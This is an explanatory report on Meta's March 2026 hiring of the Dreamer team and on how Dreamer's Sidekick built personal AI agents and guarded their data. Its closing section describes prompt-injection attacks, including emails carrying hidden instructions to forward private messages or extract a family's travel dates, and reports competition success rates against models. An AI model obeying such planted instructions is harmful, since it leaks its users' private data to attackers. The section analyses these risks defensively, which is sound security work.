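# Meta's hiring of the Dreamer team, March 2026

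## What happened on 23 March 2026, and who was involved?

Dreamer is a software company whose product let people with no technical training build personal AI agents by describing what they wanted. On 23 March 2026, Meta hired its founders and whole staff without buying the company. They joined Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL), the division that runs Meta's AI work. According to an unnamed person who spoke to Bloomberg, Dreamer stayed a separate legal entity and licensed its technology to Meta, and its investors were to get back more than they had put in. The Star ran Bloomberg's full story as *Meta hires Dreamer’s founders in latest bet*. In the previous four months, Meta had also pursued Manus, which makes a popular AI agent, and Moltbook, a social network for agents.

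An AI agent is software in which a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, decides on steps and carries them out with tools, instead of only answering questions. A chatbot asked what to do with the children at the weekend replies with suggestions. David Singleton, Dreamer's chief executive, described using an agent for the same problem in Latent Space's *Dreamer*, a podcast interview from March 2026. Using what Dreamer had stored about him, the agent messaged him one morning about that Saturday's St Patrick's Day parade, because his profile listed him as Irish.

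### How the news came out

Meta's staff heard first, through an internal post by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, on the morning of Monday 23 March. Bloomberg's reporters saw the post and based *Meta Hires Former Google Execs Behind AI Startup Dreamer* (2026) on it. The article reported that the team would join MSL, under Wang, to work on AI agents and related projects. Singleton confirmed the move on X and LinkedIn. He and the team also published a letter on Dreamer's website, and PYMNTS's *Meta Recruits Dreamer Team to Scale Personalized AI Agents* reproduces the letter's main passage.

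Meta made no further public comment. A spokesperson declined to comment to Bloomberg, and the company did not immediately respond to PYMNTS. Who joined Meta, and in which division, is still well established because Wang and Singleton gave matching accounts from opposite sides of the deal. Much less is known about what the team was hired to do. Beyond the phrase about agents and associated projects, Wang's post gave only the general aim of personal, always-on agents.

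Journalists described the deal in different ways. heise online's *Meta Platforms strengthens AI initiative with return of notable former employees* opens by saying that Meta is acquiring another AI startup, but a few paragraphs later describes the deal as apparently not a complete takeover. SiliconANGLE's *Meta acqui-hires the co-founders of agentic AI startup Dreamer* (2026) and The Decoder's *Meta acqui-hires Dreamer's entire team to bolster its lagging AI agent ambitions* both use "acqui-hire", which means a deal made mainly to obtain a company's staff. That term fits, but "hire-and-license deal" is more exact. In many acqui-hires the buyer purchases the company, whereas Meta hired Dreamer's staff and licensed its technology while the company continued to exist.

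### The division and its head

Meta set up MSL in June 2025, combining the teams that build its large general-purpose models, the people who turn those models into products, its research group FAIR (Fundamental AI Research), and a team for the next generation of models.

Wang has led the division from the start. He previously ran Scale AI, which he had co-founded, and moved to Meta when Meta invested in that company. *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) retells the division's origin as Wang and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, described it on a podcast that October, when Wang was still in charge. In April 2025 Meta had just released its Llama 4 models to a lukewarm reception, and Zuckerberg was asking people for advice. He and Wang talked for about 44 minutes. Two days later Wang sent him a long memo on what he would do in Zuckerberg's place. Its first principle was "talent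 density", meaning that a company needs few people for this work if they are very good. The second was a willingness to start again from scratch.

Dreamer matches that recipe closely. Singleton told Latent Space that he believed strongly in small teams because every extra person adds more communication than the last. He too praised his staff's talent density.

Wang had also invested in the company as an angel investor in 2024, and the team thanked him in its letter for help "from the very beginning". He was therefore on both sides of the deal, since he ran the division that hired the team and held a stake in the startup, whose backers made a profit. Neither Bloomberg nor SiliconANGLE reported the size of his stake or his part in settling the terms.

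### The founders

Press reports named three founders, Singleton, Hugo Barra and Nicholas Jitkoff, all of whom went to Meta. They met at Google in the very early days of Android, its phone operating system, while building Google's first mobile apps, and later worked on core parts of Android. On his blog, *flurries of latent creativity*, Singleton credits the start of Dreamer to "Hugo, Nicholas and others", so the founding group was somewhat larger than these three.

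Singleton rose to vice-president of engineering on Android and was general manager of Android Wear, the version for watches. He then became chief technology officer of Stripe, which processes online payments. He says he had the chance there to put some of the world's first AI agent systems into production, and that this convinced him the technology would change how people work with computers and phones. Dreamer was his first job as a chief executive.

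Barra was a vice-president of product management for Android. In 2013 he left for Xiaomi, the Chinese electronics maker, as vice-president for global operations, and early in 2017 he joined Facebook (now Meta) to run Oculus, its virtual-reality business. He left in May 2021. According to *Hugo Barra* (Fraga, 2026), he has continued to work on agents since returning to Meta, and by December 2026 he was working on Muse, the personal AI agent that the company had launched in September.

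Jitkoff, Dreamer's chief design officer, had been a leading designer of Chrome OS, Google's laptop operating system. He had also worked at Dropbox, the file-storage company, and Figma, which makes design software. According to heise online, he had worked at Meta too, which would mean that two of the three founders were returning to the company in the March deal.

All three had experience building platforms, meaning software on which other people build. Singleton told Latent Space that in the early years of smartphones, his group had to solve the problems that kept ordinary people from using the new technology. It also had to build up a base of outside developers, who sold through Google's Play Store and gave users far more than Google could have made alone. He wanted Dreamer to do both for agents. Barra had made a similar comparison on LinkedIn in February, when he called Dreamer an operating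 system for agents and pointed to the team's past work on Android, Chrome OS, the Oculus headsets and Symbian, an older phone system.

When Zuckerberg set out to rebuild Meta's AI effort in 2025, he wanted someone who could persuade the best researchers to leave their laboratories. Meta hired the Dreamer team for its expertise in everything around the models. The team used models from other companies and did not train its own.

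### The rest of the team

Singleton, who ran the company, put the headcount at "about 17 people" in the interview and said that a core of about six had built everything he had just demonstrated. His figure predates the deal by about eleven days.

Singleton described the staff as experienced. Almost everyone worked as an individual contributor, managing nobody, though many had been managers before. He thought that background was useful because directing several coding agents at once, each writing and revising software, resembles running a team. Dreamer tested job candidates for this skill. After a conventional coding exercise, candidates tried to build a complete product from an idea alongside a Dreamer engineer, using the coding agent they knew best. The engineer watched how they wrote instructions and what they did while the agent was busy.

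A few of the 17 had joined Dreamer only recently. In January 2026, before Dreamer had announced itself publicly, Singleton showed the product to 300 engineers at a showcase for startup founders. In *Community is a product decision* (2026), published on 17 March, he wrote that eight weeks later some of the people there had joined the company. Within a week of that post, these new hires were moving to Meta.

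### From /dev/agents to Meta

The company began in late 2024 as /dev/agents, a homage to Stripe's original name, /dev/payments. That November, it raised $56 million at a valuation of $500 million. It then let a small group of outsiders try an unfinished version in a closed alpha, and took the name Dreamer when it opened a public beta with a waiting list. Singleton dated his launch post 17 February 2026, 34 days before the deal.

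| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | Singleton, Barra, Jitkoff and others start /dev/agents | Latent Space |
| November 2024 | The company raises $56 million | SiliconANGLE |
| January 2026 | Singleton shows the product to 300 engineers | *Community is a product decision* |
| Early 2026 | The founders show it to Zuckerberg and Nat Friedman at Meta | PYMNTS |
| 17 February 2026 | Dreamer launches in beta | *flurries of latent creativity* |
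| 20 March 2026 | The podcast interview with Singleton comes out | Latent Space |
| 23 March 2026 | Wang and Singleton announce the move to Meta | Bloomberg |

Singleton was still talking publicly about future plans for Dreamer shortly before the hiring. AINews' *Dreamer joins Meta Superintelligence Labs* puts the hiring 11 days after the podcast recording, which would put the recording at about 12 March. In that conversation he launched a programme that would pay a few inventive users to build agents alongside his team, announced that people who contributed tools to Dreamer would earn money as others used them, and said he could not imagine working on anything else. His post of 17 March still invited entries for a $10,000 prize for the best tool, with a deadline of 15 April.

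The public record does not show whether the talks with Meta moved very fast or were already under way and he was not free to mention them. The meeting with Zuckerberg had taken place at some point since January, and Wang had been an investor for more than a year, so the two companies already had ties when the offer came. Dreamer's users had no warning, and its published plans extended weeks beyond the day its staff left.

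### Why the founders said they were going

Singleton explained the move by saying that Meta's leaders shared his goal. He and his colleagues had shown Dreamer to Zuckerberg and to Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub who had joined Meta's AI effort. The team wrote in its letter that both sides immediately saw the same future, in which "billions of people have the power to create software that makes their lives better". Singleton used nearly the same sentence on X and LinkedIn, so the three texts are effectively one statement. Barra repeated the idea in his own post and added a more personal motive, that he was glad to be "rejoining so many old friends at Meta".

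The team may have joined Meta for its reach, as the word "billions" suggests, since a shared vision does not explain why they stopped pursuing it alone. Dreamer had thousands of users and a waiting list, while Meta's apps already reach billions of people. A team that wanted everybody to make their own software could expect to achieve that sooner inside Meta. This is an inference; the founders did not give this reason in their statements.

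Nikesh Arora, the chief executive of the security company Palo Alto Networks and an early backer of Dreamer, was blunter, telling Bloomberg that Monday that the biggest challenge for an AI startup is that "it's shifting sands". Arora stood to gain from the deal and had reason to make it sound sensible, but Dreamer was vulnerable to such shifts. It relied on models from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, which had their own coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. Singleton's interviewer told him that engineers were already attached to those agents and wanted to use them inside Dreamer instead of the one his team had built.

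## How did Dreamer turn a plain-language request into a working agent?

The coding agent that Singleton's team had built was part of Sidekick, Dreamer's central assistant. A user described what they wanted in ordinary language, and Sidekick wrote the software, tested it and ran it. The result was a Dreamer agent, an app with its own code, prompts, database and screen. Singleton told Latent Space that he often thought of his sister, who is very smart but not at all technical. He said she had plenty of problems that good software could solve, but couldn't get started even with tools such as Claude Code.

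### One build, step by step

Users started building an agent by chatting in Agent Studio, the part of Dreamer for making and changing agents, which worked on a computer or a phone. The first message could be quite vague. *Designing what infinite possibilities look like*, a case study by Aerolab, the design agency that made seven of the first Dreamer apps, includes a sample chat about an app for trying on clothes digitally. The user opens with a one-sentence request. Sidekick asks for more, and the user explains that the app should turn any casual photo into a studio-style picture with good lighting, a white background and a neutral pose.

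Sidekick then checked whether it could meet the request with the user's existing agents and the available tools, which were connectors that let an agent fetch data or act in a service such as Gmail. Occasionally these were not enough. In those cases, Singleton told Latent Space, Sidekick declined the job and told the user that it needed another tool. This was a useful safeguard for people who cannot read code, because a model that starts writing code straight away can produce a convincing screen with made-up data behind it.

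If the tools were good enough, Sidekick drafted a short specification, called the "blueprint", and opened a coding environment in a virtual machine (VM), a software-simulated computer that stays separate from others on the same hardware. It then called the tools to see what data they returned. A sports feed's description might list a start time for every match, for example, but Sidekick would need a real reply to see how the time was formatted and what the feed returned when no time had been set. After these checks, Sidekick wrote the logic and the screens.

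Then it tested the result against the user's goal, fixed any problems and tested again. Singleton thought this loop mattered a great deal because a good coding model does far better when it can check the output of its changes. Sidekick reported back when the agent worked. Throughout the build, it translated the technical log into plain English, in whatever personality the user had given it. Users could also open the full log.

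Singleton said that a first build often took 10 to 15 minutes, a little longer than on some other platforms, and that the first version worked most of the time. Small changes afterwards were much faster. Ben, who writes the newsletter Ben's Bites and is a non-technical user who builds with agents, reported 6 to 10 minutes when the beta opened in February. His figure was for moderately complex apps, so the two estimates do not necessarily conflict. Neither man said how many builds he had timed, and Singleton did not give a success rate. That rate would be more useful to know than the build time, because someone who cannot read code can do little about a failed build except describe the problem and wait again.

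Once the build was finished, the agent was already running on Dreamer's servers, so the user did not have to rent a server, sign up with a database company or open an account with a model provider. Ben said he cared most about this. He built his own personal agent by talking to a coding agent in a terminal. He runs it on a small computer at home, and complained about the time he loses to keeping servers running and diagnosing crashes.

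### What a Dreamer agent consisted of

An agent could have six kinds of part. Simple ones did not need them all.

| Part | What it was for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Starting the agent without the user | An email arrives that matches a filter |
| Ordinary code | Routine steps with a definite right answer | Adding up a group's shared expenses |
| Prompt | Putting one question to a model | Choosing a conference session for this user |
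| Sidekick task | Handing over a longer job with no fixed steps | Researching an item on a to-do list |
| User interface | Showing results and taking instructions | A calendar view of a schedule |
| Database | Keeping information between one run and the next | The list of expenses entered so far |

To keep costs down, ordinary code ran first wherever it could and determined whether the agent needed a model at all. Suppose an agent watches a parent's inbox for school messages that need an answer, and three of the day's 200 emails come from the school. A line of code can pick out those three by the sender's address, almost instantly and for practically nothing, and it will pick the same three every time. Deciding whether a message needs an answer takes judgement, so the code passes the three to a model. Without that first check, the agent would make 200 model calls to get the same result, and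 each call would take time and money and carry a small risk of a wrong answer.

Singleton showed Latent Space that a Dreamer agent could start when an email matched a plain filter or one that used a model to read the message. It could also start on a webhook, an automatic signal from an outside system. Agent Studio recorded every run, including what had triggered it and the exact text of each prompt.

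A Sidekick task was the most expensive step. Instead of getting a single answer from a model, as a prompt does, it ran its own agent inside a VM, with access to Dreamer's tools and public information on the web. Several users had built to-do lists that started a Sidekick task for every item. Singleton told Latent Space that the task sometimes finished the item outright, often by calling another Dreamer agent. Otherwise it did some research and helped the user take the first step.

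These tasks also meant that part of an agent's behaviour did not exist until it ran. The Neuron's *Dreamer lets anyone build AI agents*, a summary of Barra and Singleton's interview with Mike Krieger of Anthropic, reports that Dreamer agents could start sub-agents written on the spot, using Anthropic's Agent SDK, a kit for building agents. Barra called this "quite profound" and compared it to pipes in the Unix operating system, which let people chain small programs by feeding the output of one into the next. In most apps the programmer has to foresee every function. A Dreamer agent could write a helper for a case nobody had foreseen, but Sidekick had not tested that helper because it did not exist at build time.

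Sidekick stored an agent's prompts where users could read and edit them directly. Much of the agent's quality depended on these prompts. When Aerolab made a news briefing that took account of the user's calendar, the designers first treated the calendar as another data source and displayed it on the screen. The briefing worked, but they found it flat because they had not settled how the agent should decide which news mattered and when. Plain-language requests tend to leave out that kind of decision, and although Sidekick could make a reasonable guess, someone still had to notice when the guess was dull.

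An agent's results could also appear outside its own screen, in a small panel on the user's dashboard, a feed of agents' background work, or another app. Singleton used Calendar Hero, which another community member had built. It researched the people he was about to meet and made a daily podcast briefing, which appeared in Apple Podcasts for his drive to work. He had first talked to his agent by voice but switched to podcasts, partly because his phone could download them in advance.

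Each agent stored its data in its own SQLite database. SQLite is a compact database system that keeps each database in one file, which makes it practical to create a new one for every small app. Dreamer wrote the software that managed these databases and relied on outside companies for much of the underlying infrastructure. Singleton told Latent Space that his team had built a lot of that infrastructure itself early on, before realising it should focus on the things only Dreamer was doing.

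### Tools, and why their interfaces stayed the same

Singleton called tools the base layer of the system, because an agent is only as good as the data it can fetch and the actions it can take. Each tool was built around an MCP server, a program that offers a service to AI models through the Model Context Protocol. The protocol is a common standard, so a model can use many different services in the same way. A tool could also include written skills. Each tool had a listing in Dreamer's gallery, where users found and connected it.

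Servers and skills do different jobs. OpenAI uses the same two pieces in its own products. According to OpenAI's *Build an MCP server*, the server supplies live data and controlled actions and handles authentication, which means checking who is asking. *Build skills*, also from OpenAI, describes a skill as written guidance on using the server's functions, such as what order to call them in, when to make a choice, and what form the output should take. A grocery shop's server, for example, might offer functions to search for a product and add it to a basket. A skill could then instruct the model to check the user's allergies before it adds anything.

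Dreamer made some of the tools itself and reviewed those made by outsiders before release. Before the beta, the team made sure the basic tools were good. People in the closed alpha kept trying to build things about sport, so Dreamer arranged direct data feeds for Formula One, Major League Baseball and the NFL instead of copying figures from websites. It added a recipe tool for the same reason.

The built-in tools covered general abilities such as translation, image generation, image understanding and text-to-speech. Dreamer promised to keep their interfaces stable, meaning the agreed form of a request and its reply. For translation, the request could be a text and a target language, and the reply the translated text. An agent's code depends only on this form, so Dreamer could switch to a better translation model without breaking the agents that used the tool. Singleton told Latent Space that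 the best translation model next year might well be a different one, and that people who built on the tool would get it without doing anything. Users who cared which company provided the service could choose a branded tool, such as the one for Instacart, a grocery delivery company.

A stable interface keeps only the format of the reply the same. A new model can return a correctly formatted translation that sounds stiffer than the old model's or handles names differently, and an agent's owner might notice the change without knowing its cause. To guard against this, Dreamer kept testing models before and after it adopted them.

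Singleton's interviewer, swyx, raised another problem. Dreamer had separate tools for images, speech and text, while the newest models increasingly handle all of them at once, so keeping the tools separate might one day become a limitation. He thought it would be fine in 99% of cases. Singleton replied that much of Dreamer's power lay in sub-agents, which can adapt how they work to the data they are given. That answers the objection for Sidekick tasks, but less fully for an agent whose ordinary code already calls a transcription tool and then a translation tool, since someone would have to rewrite that code to merge the two steps.

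### Who chose the model

When Sidekick built an agent, it picked a model for each job so that the user did not have to. Singleton said people should not need to think about choosing between models such as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4. His team compared models continually. swyx considered Dreamer an "agent lab" for this reason, his term for a company that trains no models but adds value by choosing well between them.

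Dreamer was open to every provider, but much of what is known about its models involves Anthropic. The conference planner that Singleton demonstrated ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, fast Anthropic model. The sub-agents used Anthropic's kit, and Ben reported that the beta launched with an Anthropic partnership. This suggests that changing supplier would have taken more work for Sidekick and its tasks than for a translation tool behind a fixed interface, though it doesn't prove that Dreamer would have struggled with other models.

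### One kit for Sidekick and for programmers

The conversation with Sidekick rested on a software development kit (SDK), a set of ready-made code for building Dreamer agents. Dreamer built this kit first. It had a command-line interface, which let people and programs use it through text commands. Programmers could write an agent by hand without talking to Sidekick, or download an existing agent's code, edit it on their own computer and upload it again.

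Sidekick wrote code using the same commands as human programmers. Singleton told Latent Space that this helped the programmers too. A model needs thorough documentation to use a command line well, and it can do only what the commands allow, so the team had to document everything and leave nothing out. The company could also spot faults early, because a confusing command would cause problems in Sidekick's builds every day.

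The shared kit was also Singleton's answer to engineers who preferred Claude Code or Codex. They could not replace Sidekick with either one inside Agent Studio, but they could export an agent's code from Dreamer and edit it with any tool they liked. He saw no need to go further, because people who had never been able to write software were not asking to use their own coding agent.

By default, Sidekick wrote in TypeScript, a version of the web language JavaScript that adds types. A type specifies what kind of thing a value is, such as a number, text, or a conference session with a title and a start time. Before the program runs, a compiler reports every place where the types do not match.

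Suppose a conference feed labels each session's start as "startTime", and the model writes code that looks for "start". The TypeScript compiler reports the exact line and that a session has no such field. The model corrects the name and compiles again within seconds, without running the app. In ordinary Python, the same error doesn't appear until the program reaches that line, which may be on a screen that no test opens. Singleton said that nothing was better for a coding agent than a loop in which it can see its mistakes and fix them.

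He did not hold this view at first. Python is his favourite language for writing by hand, and the company's first code was in Python. The company moved to TypeScript because of its type checks and because models are trained on so much of it. According to Latent Space, the checks in the company's own software ran from the database to the screen, so changing how the database stored something would cause an error in any screen that relied on the old form. The team built the agent kit on the same ideas. The compiler could not check whether an agent was useful, however. A planner that recommended the wrong talks would still compile, so Sidekick also had to run each agent and compare the result with the user's request.

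Aerolab, a professional agency, took three months to build its seven Dreamer apps, though it usually got from an idea to a working prototype in two or three days. Its staff used Claude Code to write and revise the apps, Figma Make to design them, and Sidekick mainly to check how they behaved on the platform. Dreamer was still changing every week at the time, and Barra had told the agency to aim high. He compared its apps to the first Super Nintendo games, which later developers had to match. Aerolab's experience is therefore a poor guide to how long a family's weekend planner would take, but it shows how much work could be needed to turn a first version into a polished one.

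### The conference planner

Singleton's fullest example was a planner for the AI Engineer World's Fair, a conference that swyx runs. According to *Community is a product decision*, swyx had mentioned that Dreamer could help coordinate the event, and the planner was meant to show him what was possible. Singleton thought conference apps suited Dreamer well because agencies usually build them at considerable expense, few are any good, and nobody needs them after a few days.

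In his first prompt, he named the agent AI Engineer Schedule Planner, asked for a custom schedule planner for the conference, and told Sidekick where to find the data. That one prompt produced a simple working version. He improved it with further requests, including one where he supplied a logo and asked Sidekick to use it as the title.

The finished planner had the usual functions, such as searching for a speaker and adding a session to a personal schedule, as well as a button marked "guide me". Sidekick had sorted the programme into themes, from which Singleton chose agents, code generation, and reasoning and reinforcement learning. The planner then called Haiku 4.5 once for each time slot to pick the best session for him, using those themes and what Dreamer remembered about him. Singleton told Latent Space to expect a full schedule in 30 to 40 seconds.

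Making a separate call for each slot keeps every question small enough for a cheap model. It also prevents clashes, as long as the slots do not overlap, because each slot gets only one session. But unless the code passes along the choices made for other slots, the schedule may include two nearly identical talks on the same day.

Singleton thought he had spent about 25 minutes on the planner, spread over a couple of hours between meetings the morning before. Like the 30 to 40 seconds, this figure comes from his own demonstration of his product, and he did not say whether it included time spent waiting for builds. He also had two advantages that his sister would not have had. He is an experienced engineer who knew what to ask for, and swyx had already published the conference's sessions in a form that software can read easily, including a structured feed of the whole programme. An ordinary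 web page or a PDF would have been harder for Sidekick to work with. The data also came from the previous year's conference, so the planner did not have to handle cancelled speakers or room changes.

Even if the work really took several times 25 minutes, that was short enough to make an app for a single occasion worthwhile. Singleton had made such an app for a ski trip to Big Sky, Montana. It showed which lifts were open, the weather forecast, where the group was staying and a friend's restaurant tips, and at the end of the weekend it worked out who owed money to whom.

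### Remixing

Singleton published the planner in Dreamer's gallery, where other people could copy it and ask Sidekick to change their copy. Dreamer called this remixing. Programmers have long done something similar by "forking" a project, which means copying its code to develop separately, but they need to understand the code first. A Dreamer user who liked the planner but wanted longer lunch breaks, for example, could ask for them. Aerolab considered remixing more distinctive than the agents themselves, and designed its apps as starting points for others to remix.

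It also made the step from using to building much smaller. The Neuron reports that almost every user ended up building, although the founders had expected an ordinary marketplace in which developers would build and everyone else would use the results. That was at the launch of the beta, so it describes only people who had been willing to use a closed alpha. Afterwards Dreamer gave priority on its waiting list to people who wanted to build. Neither group is strong evidence of how much of the general public would make their own software if they could.

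Dreamer kept every earlier version of an agent in its own system. The team chose this over Git, the standard among programmers, because they wanted something Sidekick could handle easily. Singleton told Latent Space that they might choose Git if they were starting again.

A user could also share an agent without giving away a copy. Singleton texted his friends a link to the ski app, and they opened it on their phones although none of them was on Dreamer yet. They all used the same agent, with one list of expenses that everyone could see. He had to ask Sidekick for the shared list, because by default each person would have seen only their own entries.

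## How did Dreamer let agents share data, and how safe was that?

Dreamer agents exchanged data only through Sidekick, which checked whether each request fitted what the user wanted. Fixed limits in software provided some of the protection. The rest depended on the judgement of a language model, and in 2026 attackers could still trick such models.

Singleton told Latent Space that software acting on someone's behalf is only useful if they can trust it. He was worried about small apps that people make by prompting a model, usually without reading the code. He expected these apps to take their users' data "willy-nilly" and to be unable to work together. Isolating every agent would solve the privacy problem, but then a calendar agent could never help a travel agent. Dreamer wanted agents to cooperate without each of them having all of the user's data.

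### The comparison with an operating system

Singleton said the team had realised it needed to build something like an operating system, with Sidekick as the kernel. A kernel is the core program of an operating system, and other programs cannot read the disk or each other's memory without going through it. To open a file, for example, a game sends a request to the kernel, which opens the file only if the game has permission.

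In this comparison, Dreamer agents were the applications and tools were the device drivers, the small programs that an operating system uses to control hardware such as a printer or camera. An application relies on a driver to handle the details of printing, and a Dreamer agent could rely on a tool to handle the details of sending an email through Gmail. Singleton's comparison also included "rings", the levels of privilege that a processor enforces. The kernel runs in the most privileged ring and applications run in less privileged ones.

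Sending everything through Sidekick made the rules much simpler. If ten agents could all contact each other directly, requests could take 90 routes, counting each direction separately, and each route might need its own rule. With Sidekick in the middle, each agent needed only one connection, but a mistake by Sidekick could affect all ten.

### From a recipe to a shopping list

Singleton's example of a recipe agent and a grocery-list agent shows how a request travelled. It relied on work that Sidekick had done when it built the two agents. Sidekick divided each agent's code into functions, which are named pieces of a program that do one job. It exported some of them, so that they were visible from outside, and kept others internal. The grocery agent might export a function called "add items" and keep its function for sorting the list by supermarket aisle internal. (These names are invented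 for illustration.)

Suppose the user picks a lasagne for Thursday and wants the ingredients on the shopping list. The request would go like this:

1. The recipe agent looks up the lasagne in its own database and works out the quantities for four people.
2. It asks Sidekick to put those ingredients on the user's shopping list.
3. Sidekick checks the request against the user's permissions and expectations, and finds that the grocery agent has a suitable function.
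4. Sidekick calls "add items" with the names and amounts, such as 500 g of minced beef.
5. The grocery agent saves the items in its own database, and Sidekick lets the recipe agent know that they are on the list.

Very little data has to pass between the two agents. The grocery agent doesn't need the cooking instructions or the user's other recipes. If the recipe agent has left out the nuts because a child is allergic to them, the grocery agent receives a list without nuts but no information about the allergy.

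If the user had no grocery agent, there would be no "add items" function to call. Sidekick knew which agents and tools each user had set up, so it could find this out before sending anything. The obvious response would be to offer to build a grocery agent, or to use a shopping tool such as Instacart if the user had connected one. A user could also avoid the handover by using a single agent. In *dreaming up personal agents*, Ben listed a recipe manager that made shopping lists and could order the food from Instacart.

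Singleton gave Latent Space a more ambitious example, from a user with one of the to-do lists that tried to complete their own items. The day before the interview, Dreamer had added a tool for Granola, an app that takes notes in meetings. The user connected it, then promised in a recorded meeting to introduce a job candidate to someone. The promise appeared on his to-do list, which got his recruiting agent to make the introduction. Singleton said this was why he and his colleagues had started the company. This is one user's story, told second-hand, but it shows that words spoken in a meeting could lead to a message to other people, through two agents that the user had built separately.

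### The safeguards

Dreamer let builders run whatever code they liked, so it could not rely on that code being harmless. It ran each user's agents in a separate virtual machine (VM), a simulated computer that held nobody else's agents. If a badly written or hostile agent got out of control, it would still be inside that VM. However, a VM does not protect users from their own agents, because an agent that can read its user's email can still misuse that email from inside the VM.

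The database provided a second barrier. Users signed in to Dreamer itself, not to each agent, and the platform recorded who owned each row of data. When several people used the same agent, each person's queries returned only their own rows, unless the builder had made the data public. The shared expenses in Singleton's ski app relied on that exception. Dreamer applied the rule for everyone, so builders with no technical training could not forget to add it. Sidekick guided them in choosing what to make public, but they could still make the wrong data public.

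Agents also needed permission to use tools, and Dreamer showed the user these permissions at installation. A user could refuse to install a weekend planner that requested access to a bank account. Singleton said Sidekick had information about which tools the user had allowed. He did not tell Latent Space whether ordinary code would also block calls to any other tool. That would be a stronger safeguard, because ordinary code can't be persuaded to make an exception.

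Permission screens only work if people understand what they are agreeing to. A commenter on Ben's newsletter, a former technologist, found it "downright scary" that non-technical people would build agents with access to their personal and financial systems. The commenter admitted to not having thought of the danger before reading an article about OpenClaw, a personal agent that people run on their own computers. The comment is not evidence of a fault in Dreamer, but if a former technologist can miss the risk, a permission screen is unlikely to make it obvious to everyone else.

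Of the outside tools Dreamer reviewed, the most sensitive one Singleton described was Attain Finance, which gave agents access to a user's financial data. Its builder, Andrew, had joined the early alpha and did not work for Dreamer. Singleton said Dreamer had carried out quite a detailed security review with the company behind the tool. Reviewers can find a tool that leaks passwords or asks for more data than it needs, but they can't check the content it will deliver later, such as an email from a criminal that arrives through a secure Gmail tool.

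These safeguards mostly governed agents on Dreamer's servers. The command-line interface that programmers used on their own computers had full access to the rest of the platform in the user's name. Singleton described it as secure and sensitive to privacy, but anyone who let a coding agent use it was trusting the agent with much of their Dreamer account.

### What Sidekick remembered

Sidekick built up a memory of each user, which made other agents more useful. For example, Singleton's weekend planner could suggest outings that suited his whole family, including two children and a dog, without asking about them every Friday. Only Sidekick could read the full memory. It gave other agents the parts it selected as relevant to their purpose, and users could inspect and delete what it had stored.

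The team changed how the memory worked several times. At first, it turned each fact into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the fact's meaning, and stored the embeddings in a database. Facts with similar meanings have similar numbers, so a question about dinner could bring up a note about a nut allergy even if the two had no words in common. Singleton told Latent Space that this worked but was more complicated than necessary. The team also tried knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between people, places and things. By March 2026, the team had settled on a system that he thought was similar to those in many other products. More than one employee was still working on memory.

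None of these methods determines which agent should receive which fact. A weekend planner clearly needs to know that the family has children and doesn't need the parents' salaries. The nut allergy is harder to decide, because it is irrelevant to a parade but very important if the planner suggests a food festival. Sidekick had to make decisions like this, and no list of rules written in advance could cover them all.

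The user's right to delete may also have been incomplete, because deleting a fact from Sidekick's memory would not necessarily remove copies that agents might have saved in their own databases.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A real kernel applies fixed rules. When a program tries to open a file, the kernel checks the permissions and gives the same answer every time, regardless of why the file is needed. Sidekick was a language model that judged whether a use of memory matched an agent's stated purpose. It had to read the request to do that, and anything it read could influence its decision.

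| Safeguard | What it rested on | What it could not stop |
|---|---|---|
| Separate VM | Code | An agent misusing its own user's data |
| Ownership of database rows | Code | A builder making private data public |
| Tool permissions | The user's choice, then Sidekick and possibly code | Misuse of a tool that the user had allowed |
| Review of tools | Staff judgement before release | Harmful text arriving through a sound tool |
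| Requests between agents | Sidekick's judgement | A harmful request that looked reasonable |
| Access to memory | Sidekick's judgement | A believable excuse for wanting a private fact |

The limits on which functions an agent exported depended partly on code and partly on Sidekick's judgement. Code could keep an internal function hidden from the outside, but Sidekick decided which functions to hide when it built the agent. If Sidekick exported a function that deleted every item on a list, the code would make that function available.

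Judgement has an advantage over fixed rules. On many systems, once someone lets an app read their contacts, the app can copy the whole address book to its maker's servers. The kernel allows this because the user gave permission. Sidekick could detect that a birthday reminder did not need 800 phone numbers. Singleton's users were not going to write detailed access rules themselves, so he needed a gatekeeper that could assess what people expected. But an attacker can try to mislead such a gatekeeper.

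### Hidden instructions

The best-known way to mislead an agent is prompt injection, in which someone puts instructions into material that the agent will read. A language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text, and it can treat one as the other. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives the example of an assistant that manages someone's inbox. A spam email contains instructions to forward the user's private messages to the attacker, and the assistant follows them.

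As *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) explains, the attacker only has to place text somewhere the agent will look, such as a web page, an email, a document or a database record. The attacker doesn't have to break into the user's account or talk to the agent. Dreamer agents looked in all four places. Some also started automatically when an email arrived, so a stranger who knew the user's address could supply the text and set the agent running.

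A Dreamer agent that answers messages from a child's school could be tricked into requesting private data. An attacker could send it an email that appears to come from the school office, with a hidden line asking for the family's travel dates. If the agent followed that line, it would ask Sidekick for the dates "to reply to the school". The request would fit the agent's stated purpose, because it might well need to tell the school when the child will be away. Sidekick would have to detect the trick, perhaps without seeing the email that prompted the request.

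*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (March 2026) reported the results of a public competition in which 464 people attempted more than 271,000 indirect prompt injections against 13 models that were using tools, writing code or operating a computer. An attempt counted as a success only if the model carried out the harmful action and also met the test's conditions for concealing it. About 3% of attempts (8,648) succeeded. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates ranging from 0.5% to 8.5%.

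Even the lowest of those rates is a problem when attackers can keep trying. At 0.5%, someone who made 200 independent attempts would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and the competition helped attackers by showing them the full conversation, which a stranger emailing a Dreamer user could not see. But attackers can also reuse successful attacks. The organisers found some that worked on several tasks and model families, and those that succeeded against the most resistant models often worked on the others too.

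Attacks succeeded much more often in earlier tests. The survey cites benchmarks in which more than 60% of attacks succeeded, and a study of coding agents, including Claude Code and Cursor, in which 50% to 80% did. These tests differ too much from the competition to show exactly how much models have improved.

In the competition, a model's resistance to being tricked depended more on its family and training than on how capable it was. The small, fast models that Sidekick picked for simple jobs could therefore do the work well and still be easy to trick, so Dreamer would have had to test their resistance separately.

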